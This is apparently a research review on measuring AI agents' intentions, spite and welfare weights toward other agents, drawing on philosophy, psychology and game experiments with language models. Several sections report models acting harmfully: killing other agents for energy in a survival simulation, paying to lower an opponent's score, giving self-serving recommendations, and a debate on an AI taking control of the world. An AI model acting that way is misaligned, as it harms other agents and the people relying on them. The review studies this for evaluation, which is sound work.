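The first A did need B's jobs gone, because that freed the slots. B's operator could reasonably object that wanting the jobs gone amounts to wanting B harmed. Philosophers call this the closeness problem. Someone can describe an aim so narrowly that it excludes a harm that almost automatically comes with it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever. The lever diverts the trolley onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the causal model has separate variables for the man being hit and the man dying, whoever pulls the lever intends the trolley to hit him but does not intend his death. If the model has only a variable for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model fits someone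 who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

The choice of variables affects how an evaluator should test A. The evaluator can guarantee B's −4 by deducting points from B while leaving its jobs in the queue. The first A gains nothing from that and keeps cancelling. But if the evaluator removes B's jobs instead, the slots become free, and filling the queue earns A at least 12. The first A then switches as well. It aimed at the jobs being gone, but an evaluator who recorded the test only as "B's loss guaranteed" would mistake it for the second or third A.

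The distinction is useful because it predicts what A will do when it has a better option. If A could move B's jobs to an idle machine without giving anything up, the first A would have no reason to refuse, while the other two would lose what they were after. A report on the first A should therefore state that it aimed to remove the jobs and, if it knew B would lose by this, that it foresaw the loss. Whether that amounts to oblique intent is a separate question.

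Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more general version of this problem in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A tennis player's behaviour often fits both the goal of winning and the goal of winning by a certain margin. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

An evaluator can partly answer this objection by varying the guarantee. Suppose the guarantee changes so that filling the queue leaves B at −1 instead of −4. The second A still gets its bonus, so filling is worth 13 and it switches. For the third A, filling is worth only 10.5 against 11 for cancelling, so it keeps cancelling, and it would switch only if the guarantee left B below −2. This distinguishes the second A, which wants B below zero, from the third, which wants B as low as possible. Still, this method can only compare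 descriptions that the evaluator thought to test.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that agents respond to one another, which can make their goals computationally intractable to model. For example, B might resubmit its jobs, and A might cancel them because it expects B to do so. Fixing B's final score removes B's response from the test, but the result doesn't show how A behaves when B can respond.

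### Unlikely aims

Agents sometimes aim at outcomes they don't expect to achieve. Suppose the second A thinks that cancelling has only a 40% chance of pushing B below zero, because B may have backups. Cancelling is worth 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 10.2 to A, so A cancels. If filling the queue would also push B below zero in the same 40% of cases, filling is worth 11.2 and A switches, which shows that A was aiming at B's loss even though it expected to fail.

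Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find "intends" an odd word when an attempt is unlikely to succeed. People who buy a lottery ticket hope to win, and a surgeon whose operation has a 30% chance of success hopes to cure the patient. But Ashton notes that the law does not treat an attempt as less intentional because it was unlikely to succeed. That rule seems better for judging A, because an agent that tries to hurt B with little chance of success will probably try again if it gets a better chance.

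Many agents also behave differently from run to run, so the evaluator has to compare rates. If A cancels in 60% of ordinary runs and 55% of runs with the guarantee, a small sample can't show whether the guarantee made a difference. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, computes an "intention quotient" from what the agent did and gives no verdict if the quotient falls between two thresholds, or if the agent had too little influence over the outcome. The evaluator then adds similar scenarios and averages the results, which may still be inconclusive.

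### Why people call bad side effects intentional

Asking people to read the logs and judge A's intentions is easier than running these tests, but their answers depend partly on whether the effect was good or bad. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003), a company chairman starts a programme purely for profit, knowing but not caring that it will also affect the environment. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which recreates classic experiments to test how well AI agents simulate the participants, Knobe put the story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. For a second story, about a lieutenant and his soldiers, the figures were 77% and 30% among 42 people.

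Under the guarantee test, the chairman aimed at neither effect, because he would have started the programme whatever was going to happen to the environment. Human raters would therefore probably call the first A's harm to B intentional but give A no credit if its actions happened to help B. A study that relied on their labels could find more deliberate harm than deliberate kindness among agents that cared about neither.

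Knobe thinks the results show that moral considerations influence how people use the word "intentionally". *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) describes a theory in which people who see suffering infer that someone intended it. Either way, it seems better to avoid the word and ask raters whether A would still have cancelled if B would have lost the same amount anyway.

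Replacing human raters with language models may not help. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) asked models to rate intention from 0 to 10 in 80 scenarios like Knobe's. Three models were tested before and after fine-tuning, the further training that makes a text predictor follow instructions. Before it, they rated bad side effects as only 0.06 to 0.51 points more intentional than good ones. Afterwards, the gap was between 1.60 and 3.83 points. A larger fine-tuned model, Gemma 2 27B, rated bad effects 9.83 and good ones 3.76. Among 22 people who rated some of the same scenarios, the gap was 3.15.

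Raimondi and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap in the three main models by replacing the activity at one layer with activity from the same model before fine-tuning. Scores on standard ability tests changed by only about 1% on average. But the replacement discards everything the fine-tuned model computed in earlier layers, so the bias may not be confined to that layer. The models are also small open ones from 2023 and 2024, and the judges that evaluators use today may behave differently.

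### KindMARL

Some researchers have tried to give learning agents their own measure of one another's intentions. In KindMARL, a training method from Alamiyan-Harandi, Hassanjani and Ramazi (2023), in *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent learns to predict how its surroundings will change after everyone acts. It then estimates what would have happened if a fellow agent had chosen differently. The fellow's "intention" is

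d = l / max(L)

where l is the size of the change that followed the fellow's actual choice, and L lists the changes that its other options would have produced.

KindMARL builds on inequity aversion, which typically reduces an agent's reward when it earns more than others. KindMARL multiplies each difference in reward by d, so an agent that earns more than another loses more reward if the other agent's choice had a large effect on its surroundings.

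Alamiyan-Harandi and colleagues tested KindMARL in two games in which agents share a supply of apples. In Cleanup, an agent has to clean a river before apples will grow. Over seven runs, KindMARL agents earned an average total of 757.4, compared with 401.6 for agents with plain inequity aversion and 470.9 for agents that learned only from their own rewards. In Harvest, picking apples too fast stops them from growing back. The average totals there, over five runs, were 678.5 for KindMARL, 494.7 for inequity aversion and 622.2 for agents that learned only from their own rewards.

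The researchers also used the method to control traffic lights at 16 simulated junctions, based on data from Hangzhou, China. With standard settings, the average journey took 316.9 seconds under KindMARL and 336.7 under plain inequity aversion. After the researchers tuned both methods, plain inequity aversion did better, at 309.1 seconds against KindMARL's 319.9. KindMARL's best setting made the penalty for being ahead negative. According to the printed formula, this gave agents a bonus for outdoing their neighbours, which is strange for a method based on kindness.

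d measures influence, not intention. It doesn't depend on what the fellow believed or wanted, or on whether the change was good or bad. Suppose B observes only its own score, which was 2 before A acted. Cancelling lowers the score by 6 and staying out raises it by 6, while A's other options change it by less. Both acts then get a d of 1, and all three versions of A get the same d for cancelling. The comparison of rewards does distinguish being ahead from being behind, but it also leaves out why A acted.

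Even as a measure of influence, d misses some effects because it compares the new state with the previous one. If B's score was 0 and A fills the queue, B's score stays at 0 and d is 0, although B would have had a score of 6 if A had shared.

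## Estimating how much weight an agent gives to others' welfare

Once an evaluator knows that A values B's gain or loss for itself, the next thing to find out is how much A would give up for it. The simplest approach is to assume that A maximises

A's payoff + w × B's payoff

where w is the welfare weight, which is negative if A counts B's losses as gains. With the cluster's payoffs, each option is the best one for a different range of w:

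| A's action | Value to A | A chooses it when w is |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 8w | above 4.5 |
| Share it | 9 + 6w | between 1/6 and 4.5 |
| Fill the queue | 10 | between −1/4 and 1/6 |
| Cancel B's jobs | 9 − 4w | below −1/4 |

The thresholds of 1/6 and −1/4 came up earlier, and they hold only if A understands its options and knows B is waiting.

A single choice gives only a range for w, but an evaluator can narrow it by changing how much A loses by sharing. If A lost k instead of 1, it would share whenever w was above k/6. If A shares when k is 2 but not when k is 3, its w is between 1/3 and 1/2. A priced choice is a test like this, where the agent loses a known amount by helping or sparing the recipient. Help given at no loss to the agent is weak evidence of a high w, because even a w of 0.001 is enough to produce it.

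The value of w depends on the units of both payoffs, so a w from the cluster can't be compared with one from a game played for points unless the two are on a common scale.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists have measured this trade-off in people for decades under the name social value orientation, which they express as an angle. Suppose we plot A's payoff on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, and let A pick any point on a circle around the origin. If A gives B's payoff weight w, it picks the point in the direction (1, w), so w is the tangent of the angle. An agent that cares only about itself is at 0°, one that weighs both payoffs equally is at 45°, and one that wants the largest possible lead is at −45°. In the cluster, A shares if its angle is above about 9.5° and cancels if it is below about −14°.

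To estimate the angle, Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, designed a slider test. A person sees six lines, each running between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, and marks the point they like best on each. One line runs from 100 for the person and 50 for the stranger to 50 for the person and 100 for the stranger. The score is

angle = arctan [(average for the other − 50) / (average for self − 50)]

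People with angles above 57.15° count as altruists, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualists, and those below −12.04° as competitive.

The scores are stable. When 46 people took the test twice, a week apart, 89% stayed in the same category, and the correlation between their two scores was 0.915, compared with 0.599 for an older test that uses a full circle. But a stable score doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. Among 100 other people, its correlation with cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma was 0.239.

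The slider score also differs from the angle whose tangent is w, because six lines don't make a circle. An agent with a constant w always prefers one end of a line to the rest of it, so it can produce only a few scores. Working through the six lines gives these:

| w | Slider score | Category | Choice in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.43 | −16.26° | Competitive | Cancel |
| −0.43 to 0 | −7.82° | Individualist | Cancel if below −0.25, otherwise fill |
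| 0 to 0.41 | 7.82° | Individualist | Fill if below 0.17, otherwise share |
| 0.43 to 1 | 37.09° | Prosocial | Share |
| 1 to 2.33 | 52.91° | Prosocial | Share |
| Above 2.33 | 61.39° | Altruist | Share if below 4.5, otherwise stay out |

Agent A would cancel B's jobs if its w were −0.3 and share if it were 0.3, but the slider classifies it as an individualist in both cases. Murphy and colleagues advise against using the categories because they discard information. The exact score doesn't help with agents like these, because a w of 0.3 and a w of 0.01 both give 7.82°. An evaluator who wants to measure weights in this range should add lines with other slopes.

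A careless respondent who marks the middle of every line scores about 22.6°, just inside the prosocial range. An independent assessment, *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, found that the slider was the most stable of three tests but sorted random answers unevenly into its categories. A model that doesn't understand the task could therefore look mildly kind. Murphy and colleagues reduce this risk by checking whether a person's answers imply a consistent ranking. In their study, 98% of subjects' answers did.

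### Whether the weight predicts anything

A sceptic can object that we can find an objective to fit any behaviour. If A shares on Monday and cancels on Tuesday, we can always claim that w was 0.3 on Monday and −0.3 on Tuesday, but a weight fitted afterwards in this way doesn't explain the behaviour.

We can test whether a constant w describes an agent by estimating w from some of its choices and using it to predict others. For example, the A that gave up 2 to share but would not give up 3 has a w between 1/3 and 1/2. It should therefore give up 3 to bring B 10, which requires a w of at least 0.3, but refuse to give up 6 for the same gain, which requires at least 0.6. If either prediction is wrong, no constant w describes A's choices.

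Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran a test of this kind on 176 students. Each student divided tokens with a stranger eight or eleven times, and the value of a token to each of them changed between decisions. Giving the stranger one point meant giving up between a quarter of a point and four points. GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, roughly says that someone who has chosen division A over division B will not later choose B when they could have had A with tokens left over. Choices that obey this axiom could have come from a single well-behaved objective.

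Only 18 students broke this or a related rule, and all but three did so by a small margin. This low number is informative because 78% of simulated students who chose at random broke the rules with eight decisions, and 95% did with eleven. Objectives fitted to the students' choices also roughly predicted how people had behaved in other experiments. For example, they predicted a cooperation rate between 6% and 22% in an earlier prisoner's dilemma study, where the actual rate was 20%.

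However, consistency does not imply a constant w. About 23% of the students always kept everything, which fits a w of 0. Another 6% gave every token to whoever would earn more from it, which fits a w of 1. But 14% equalised the two payoffs at every price, which no constant w can produce, because an agent with a constant w gives everything when the price of giving is below some threshold and nothing when it is above.

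Consistency also doesn't prove concern. An agent with a fixed rule of passing on half its tokens would satisfy the axiom perfectly, even if it had never considered what the tokens were worth to anyone. Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, sets a stricter standard: a system has a preference for an outcome only if it chooses actions that it believes make the outcome more likely across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training. The agent that shares its tokens would probably fail this standard if the task were about job queues instead. Consistency alone is not rare in language models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds stable preferences about how models spend their time, though these are not preferences about anyone else's welfare.

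### Motives that a single weight can hide

In the cluster, sharing leaves A with 9 points and B with 6, the most equal of the four outcomes. An A that dislikes inequality therefore shares, just like an A with a w of 1. To tell them apart, the evaluator can give B 15 points beforehand. The A with a w of 1 still shares. For the A that dislikes inequality, sharing would now leave it 12 points behind B, filling the queue would leave it 5 behind, and cancelling would leave it 2 behind, so it cancels if it cares only about equality.

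Murphy and colleagues added nine lines to their test to distinguish people who want to equalise the payoffs from people who want to maximise the total. Of 79 people who had chosen prosocially throughout, 54% were closer to equalising and 45% were closer to maximising. So some people who score as "prosocial" would help a stranger who was already better off, while others might not.

Spite is even harder to separate from a positional preference. Suppose A cares nothing for B's payoff as such but gets an extra v for each unit of its lead. Its objective is then

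A's payoff + v × (A's payoff − B's payoff)

Filling the queue is worth 10 + 10v to A and cancelling is worth 9 + 13v, so A cancels when v is above 1/3. Rearranging the objective shows that it ranks every pair of payoffs exactly as a welfare weight of w = −v/(1 + v) would, so no choice between payoffs to A and B can distinguish these two agents. When v is 1/3, w is −1/4, the same threshold as before.

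The equivalence has a limit, because −v/(1 + v) always stays above −1. If A gives up 2 to make B lose only 1, A's lead shrinks, so spite can explain the choice but a wish for a larger lead can't. Other positional preferences are easier to rule out. If A only wants to finish ahead, it has no reason to cancel B's jobs, because it already leads by 10 after filling the queue.

Researchers don't always distinguish spite from putting relative position first. *neuralFOMO* (2025) reports that a language model gave up four points to lower its opponent's score, and describes this choice as both. The opponent had just made an aggressive move, so the model may also have been retaliating.

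Some people object to another person's earnings only when they themselves are behind. Andreoni and Miller gave 34 students and the strangers they were paired with fixed numbers of tokens, and let the students set the value of every token, for both parties, anywhere from 0 to 10 cents. A student with 10 tokens facing a stranger with 130 would earn $1 and the stranger $13 at 10 cents a token, or 60 cents and $7.80 at 6 cents. Eight students set a value below the maximum at least once, mostly when they were behind. If they had put a constant negative weight w on the stranger's earnings, any student who wanted to reduce the value at all would have reduced it to zero, and only one ever did. A dislike of being behind fits these choices better than a constant wish to see the stranger earn less.

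A weight can also depend on who the recipient is or what it has done. In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Levine (1998) lets the weight a player puts on an opponent's income depend on the weight the player thinks the opponent has. Suppose A's w for B is the average of 0.2 and the w it thinks B has. If A thinks B's weight is 0.4, its own is 0.3 and it shares. If A thinks B's weight is −0.8, its own is −0.3 and it cancels. A can therefore be kind to one agent and cruel to another, and a false belief about B is enough to make A cruel to B instead of kind, or kind instead of cruel.

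Results from such models depend heavily on the formula. Levine's main estimates imply that 72% of people would pay more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, the same exchange rate at which A starts to cancel B's jobs. A later model drops the assumption that the weight changes linearly with the other's perceived altruism, and it does not imply that most people enjoy seeing others suffer.

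### How training could produce spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what other agents want. The center researches how to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. Its definition covers agents that want to harm others in general, anyone they think has wronged them, or members of a particular group.

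An agent may be spiteful only under some conditions, so an average over recipients can miss spite. If A's weight w is 0.3 for nine agents and −0.5 for a tenth, its average is 0.22, well above the threshold for sharing. An evaluator can test for vengefulness by repeating a choice and changing only what B did beforehand, and for hostility to a group by changing only which group B belongs to.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways in which training might produce spite. In one, spite can benefit an agent because others fear it. If they know that the agent will accept heavy losses to hurt anyone who opposes it, they give way, and the agent does better than a milder one would. This works only if others can tell that the agent is spiteful. In economic models of the process, selection does not favour such preferences when nobody can observe them.

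Harming rivals can also raise an agent's score directly when trainers keep only the winner. Suppose B has already earned 12 elsewhere. If A fills the queue, it loses 10 to 12. If A cancels B's jobs, it wins 9 to 8. Training on wins would reinforce cancelling, but training on A's own payoff would discourage it.

Agents can also learn spite from people. A system trained to imitate humans who retaliate even when they gain nothing from it may learn to want the retaliation. Finally, an agent may apply a useful habit too widely. For example, one that learned to punish cheats in training may keep punishing where this deters nobody. Training may also fail to correct excessive harshness. If every agent cooperates because a single betrayal would bring permanent punishment, nobody carries out the punishment, so the agents never learn that it was too severe.

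These mechanisms suggest some precautions that take fairly little effort, such as selecting agents by their own performance instead of their rank, rewarding them for benefits to others, and filtering vengeful examples out of the training data. The Center on Long-Term Risk is not confident that these would work on a system that has acquired goals its developers didn't intend. It also notes that rivals might offer worse terms to an agent they saw as less spiteful, though it expects this effect to be small.

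### Spite or useful punishment

An agent that never punished anyone would be easy to cheat, so developers don't want to train away all punishment. But a single punishment looks the same whether the agent wants to deter cheating or make the cheater suffer.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes a simple test. A model and a partner each start with 100 points and decide whether to give up 50 so that the other receives 100. The model is told that it gave and its partner did not. It can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. On payoffs alone, punishing is worthwhile only if w, the weight the model gives to the partner's welfare, is below −0.2. There is only one round, so punishing can't improve the partner's later behaviour toward the model.

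Even here, the model could be punishing for another reason. It has 50 points left and the partner has 200, so it may only be trying to narrow the gap. To rule this out, an evaluator could add a version in which the partner is ahead by luck and never had the chance to give.

Punishment in a single-round game may still be motivated by deterrence. A threat to punish deters people only if they expect the punisher to carry it out even when doing so no longer helps, so a sensible policy might include punishing a stranger in a one-off encounter. People do take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites research suggesting that people care more about whether a punishment matches the offence than whether it prevents another, even though they say they punish to deter.

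Taylor distinguishes punitiveness, the tendency to punish out of proportion, from enforcing norms or deterring harm. One test is to let A choose the size of the penalty and tell it how much is enough to stop B. If A only wants to deter B, it has no reason to choose a larger penalty. Another test is to offer A, at the same price, a lock that would keep B from cheating again without hurting B. If A turns down the lock and hurts B instead, it is probably spiteful, unless someone else is watching who might need deterring.

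### Kindness that serves the agent

An agent can also be kind for its own benefit. If A expects a favour worth f in return, it shares when

6w + f > 1

With f at 2, an A with a w of −0.1 still shares, because sharing is worth 10.4 to it and filling the queue 10. An observer who left out the favour would conclude that w was above 1/6 and mistake a slightly hostile agent for an altruist. To measure w, the evaluator has to remove such reasons by design:

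| Reason to help | What A gains | Design that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Return favours | B leaves room for A tomorrow | A and B never meet again, and B can't affect A |
| Reputation | Other agents treat A better | Nobody who deals with A later learns what it chose |
| Instructions | A does what its operator asked | The prompt gives A's task and says nothing about how to treat others |
| Approval | A earns a better rating from whoever is watching | Nothing suggests that anyone will read or score the choice |

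The desire for approval affects how much people give a good deal. Students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment gave strangers 23% of the money when a token was worth the same to giver and recipient. In two earlier studies that used a double-blind procedure meant to hide each person's choice even from the experimenters, people gave 9.2% and 15%. The studies differed in other ways, so concealment may not account for the whole difference.

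Changing a test to remove a reason for kindness can accidentally add a reason for selfishness. If the prompt tells A to maximise its own score, A may refuse to share out of obedience, so its w stays unknown. A similar doubt arises when A works for a user, because the unit it would give up belongs to the user. It helps to tell A that the unit is its own and that its operator has no view on how A spends it.

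An agent can act kindly without giving any weight to others' welfare or hoping for a reward. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, studies "Kantian" agents, which choose the action that would be best for them if everyone did the same. In a prisoner's dilemma where both players get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, such an agent cooperates because 2 is more than 1, without considering the other player's payoff. If B has no choice to make, as in the cluster, supposing that B does the same changes nothing, and a Kantian A fills the queue. Tests with a passive recipient are therefore better for measuring w than games in which both sides choose.

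No experimental design can remove the influence of habit. A may have learned to share because sharing earned approval during training, and it may go on sharing when nobody is watching. It seems reasonable to count such a habit as a welfare weight if A responds correctly to new trade-offs, giving up more when B stands to gain more. If A shares regardless of the amounts, it has learned a rule about sharing instead.

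### Two proposals for kind AI

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggests measuring an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He suggested this in a debate about whether an AI that had taken control of the world would kill everyone. He was interested in very small amounts of kindness because an AI with vast resources might need to spend only a trillionth of them to let humanity live well. He argues that humans give well over a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures, so it would be odd to be certain that AI systems will give nothing.

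This share differs from w. An agent with a constant w of one millionth gives nothing unless each unit it gives up would bring the recipient more than a million units. The share suits an agent that values each additional unit less than the one before. If such an agent maximises the logarithm of its own resources plus s times the logarithm of the recipient's, and the recipient has nothing else, it spends s/(1 + s) of its resources on the recipient, which is almost exactly one millionth when s is one millionth. Christiano's measure does not require putting both parties' welfare on one scale, but it counts what the agent spends rather than what the recipient gains, so badly chosen help scores as high as good help.

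Nate Soares, another researcher in the debate, thinks most of the difficulty is in defining what it means for people to "get what they want". An AI might grant people's wishes in a way that ruins everyone except the most careful wishers, or it might try to satisfy a baby's preferences and have to decide whether the baby should grow up. He expects most ways of caring about weaker agents to turn out badly for those agents. Christiano replies that an ordinary helper tries something else when it sees that its help is unwelcome, and that an AI can avoid an outcome people consider as bad as death without getting their preferences exactly right. Soares's cases are good reasons to check what happened to the recipient as well as what the agent gave up.

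Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, proposes a method for training kindness, rather than a measure like Christiano's. He defines kindness as an intrinsic motivation to maximise another individual's reward. In a conversation, the model writes a reply and then the other person's next message. The method swaps the two names, works out what reward the other person would have received and trains the model on it. Hewson reports no experiments.

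The method needs the other person's reward function but substitutes the model's own. Hewson acknowledges that this assumes other people have the same goals as the model, which he expects to be far from the truth. If A learned to value finished jobs above all, it would help B finish jobs, even if B would prefer fewer, more reliable results. He also points out that the method considers only one recipient, who may ask the model to do something unkind to somebody else.

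Literally maximising B's reward would also make A stay out of the cluster and give up all 10 of its own units, when sharing would have given B 6 of the 8 units while A gave up only 1. Hewson's full training signal also includes ordinary human feedback on the model's behaviour, which might limit this, but he doesn't say how to balance that feedback against B's reward.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gives a reason to doubt that maximising is the right aim. He says that being nice means giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake, but an agent that served every preference would have to serve a sadist's. He argues that niceness also includes respect for boundaries. He imagines someone who wakes up in a peaceful civilisation that spends everything it has on making paperclips, and he thinks this person should mostly leave it alone, however much better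 its resources could be used. Similarly, if A broke into B's account and rearranged B's jobs so that they ran faster, A would raise B's payoff and score a high w, even though B might have preferred that A ask first.

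## Evidence from games and from choices with a price

Researchers have given language models many choices with the same structure as the cluster. Most of these choices come from experimental economics, where each game removes some reasons for helping or hurting so that the others are easier to see.

### Dividing money

In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who can't refuse or retaliate. This removes bargaining as a reason to give, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that researchers still interpret the gifts variously as altruism, adherence to a fairness norm or concern for one's self-image.

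The game is also a crude way to measure w. Each dollar given away costs the giver a dollar, so an agent with a constant w below 1 keeps everything. An agent with a w of 0.5 would look completely selfish in the game, even though it would share the cluster. No constant w makes an even split better than every other split, so a model that reliably splits the money evenly is probably following a fairness rule.

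*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with ten wordings of the task, repeating each wording ten times. Most models typically gave away half the money, whereas people give away about 28% on average. Models that departed from half usually gave more, although Qwen 2.5 7B was more often selfish. This may not be generosity, because a model has no obvious use for dollars. The paper's possible explanations include a lack of self-interest or goals, biases from training, and a tendency to treat fairness as the safe answer.

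Some models also changed how much they gave for reasons unrelated to the recipient. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous. Several models gave more under the long set of standing instructions that DeepSeek had written for its own chatbot. These models were small or ageing even in 2025, but in *Sparks of Rationality*, newer models that reason before answering also gave more when the researchers induced sadness. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately uses this sensitivity by comparing prompts that differ only in whether they call the model "generous" or "selfish".

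### The slider on recent models

The slider varies the price of helping, so it can detect some weights below 1 that the dictator game misses. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that assessments of social value orientation had mostly found language models to be prosocial.

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave the slider's six main items to eight models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. They asked the models to choose as a participant in some runs and to predict a participant's choices in others. They also listed the nine options on each line in either the usual order or reverse. With the usual order, GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when choosing and as prosocial when predicting. That difference could be legitimate, since a selfish agent may expect others to be kind. Reversing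 the options should not affect the scores, but it lowered the average score and raised GPT-5.4's.

Across the eight models, Saponara and colleagues also found no relationship between a model's slider score and how it played the Centipede Game. In this game, two players take turns to stop or pass while a shared pot grows by 40 points a turn. Whoever stops takes 75% of the pot, and the other player gets 25%. In one version, passing all the way to the end splits the pot equally. GPT-5.1 always passed in that version, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always stopped from the third turn on.

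The game is an imperfect check, because a selfish player also passes if it expects the other player to pass back a larger pot. Three of the eight models also had success rates below 23% on a comprehension quiz about the game, and the researchers had turned reasoning off in all eight. Still, when the researchers gave the models real people's slider answers and told them to act accordingly, higher scores generally led them to pass more. The models could work out how a prosocial player would behave, but that doesn't mean they had prosocial preferences.

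### Paying to destroy

In a money-burning game, a player can give up money to reduce someone else's earnings and gets nothing in return. Cancelling B's jobs in the cluster has the same structure. The game rules out profit as a motive, but not envy, revenge or disapproval. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) gave people 40 tokens that they could spend on cutting other people's bonuses, and told them that nobody would gain from it. The researchers designed the game so that the main reason to burn money would be that the target didn't deserve it, having looked up a language model's answer. People can therefore destroy money because they think the target got it unfairly, without placing a negative weight on the target's welfare. They can also do it for revenge, as in the punishment game from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. A money-burning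 test of spite would need a target that has done nothing wrong and isn't ahead.

Agents can also destroy for gain, as in the simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). The simulation is based on Sugarscape, a classic model in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. A language model controls each agent, which uses energy whether it moves or stays put and dies when it runs out. The agent can collect energy, give it to others, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt describes these rules but sets no goal.

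In the harshest test, two neighbouring agents each started with 20 units of energy and there was no more to collect. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Among them, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials, and GPT-4.1 never shared. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's table shows a fall from 50% to zero, but its text describes the opposite.

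Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's change as a sign that its aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. A change in response to one sentence in a prompt is weak evidence for that, and the sample appears to be very small. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times without the sentence and once with it, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The paper also concludes that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

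The attacks are not evidence of spite either, because the attacker gains energy. An agent with a w of 0 has a reason to attack, so declining to attack is more informative. It suggests either some concern for the other agent or a rule against killing. In a later simulation, *The Energy Society* (2026), generating text uses up an agent's budget, and agents sometimes gave self-serving recommendations when they were competing.

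### A society of 225 agents

Most of these games have only two players. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) placed 225 agents in nine city blocks, each with room for 50. Residents are best off when their block is half full, and better off slightly above half than equally far below it, so agents have a reason to leave emptier blocks for fuller ones.

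For example, if an agent leaves a block of 20 for a block of 29, its own utility rises from 0.8 to 0.9 by the study's formula. The 19 residents it leaves behind lose 0.04 each and the 29 it joins lose 0.02 each, a total loss of 1.34. The researchers call this a selfish gain. The reverse move, which they call an altruistic sacrifice, lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 and raises the others' total by 1.34.

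Without communication, 54.5% of o3-mini's moves were egoistic and none were altruistic, while 53.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves were altruistic and none were egoistic. Gemini's agents also spread themselves perfectly evenly across the blocks. A public message board raised the altruistic share from 0% to 22.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 0.3% to 2.7% for o1-mini. Li and colleagues divide the models into "Adaptive Egoists" and "Altruistic Optimizers" and treat the difference as inherent.

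The prompt told agents to consider both their own utility and that of the whole system, so the altruistic models may simply have followed this instruction more closely. The sacrifices were also small. In the example, any w above 0.075 makes the reverse move worthwhile, and the altruistic category includes moves that involve no loss to the agent. The percentages may also come from very few moves. Gemini's figures without the message board exactly match what 13 moves would produce if seven were altruistic.

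### Cooperation across developers and generations

The largest of these studies, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), covers 25 models from seven developers playing 38 games, with 826,990 decisions in all. The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but in the prisoner's dilemma their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the game once.

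A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size or generation did, but rates still varied a lot among models from the same developer, so a result for one model is weak evidence about its successor. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Google's rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

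An agent may cooperate in early rounds to earn cooperation later, so a high rate of cooperation isn't necessarily kind. In the final round, the agent no longer has that reason to cooperate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first of ten rounds and never in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

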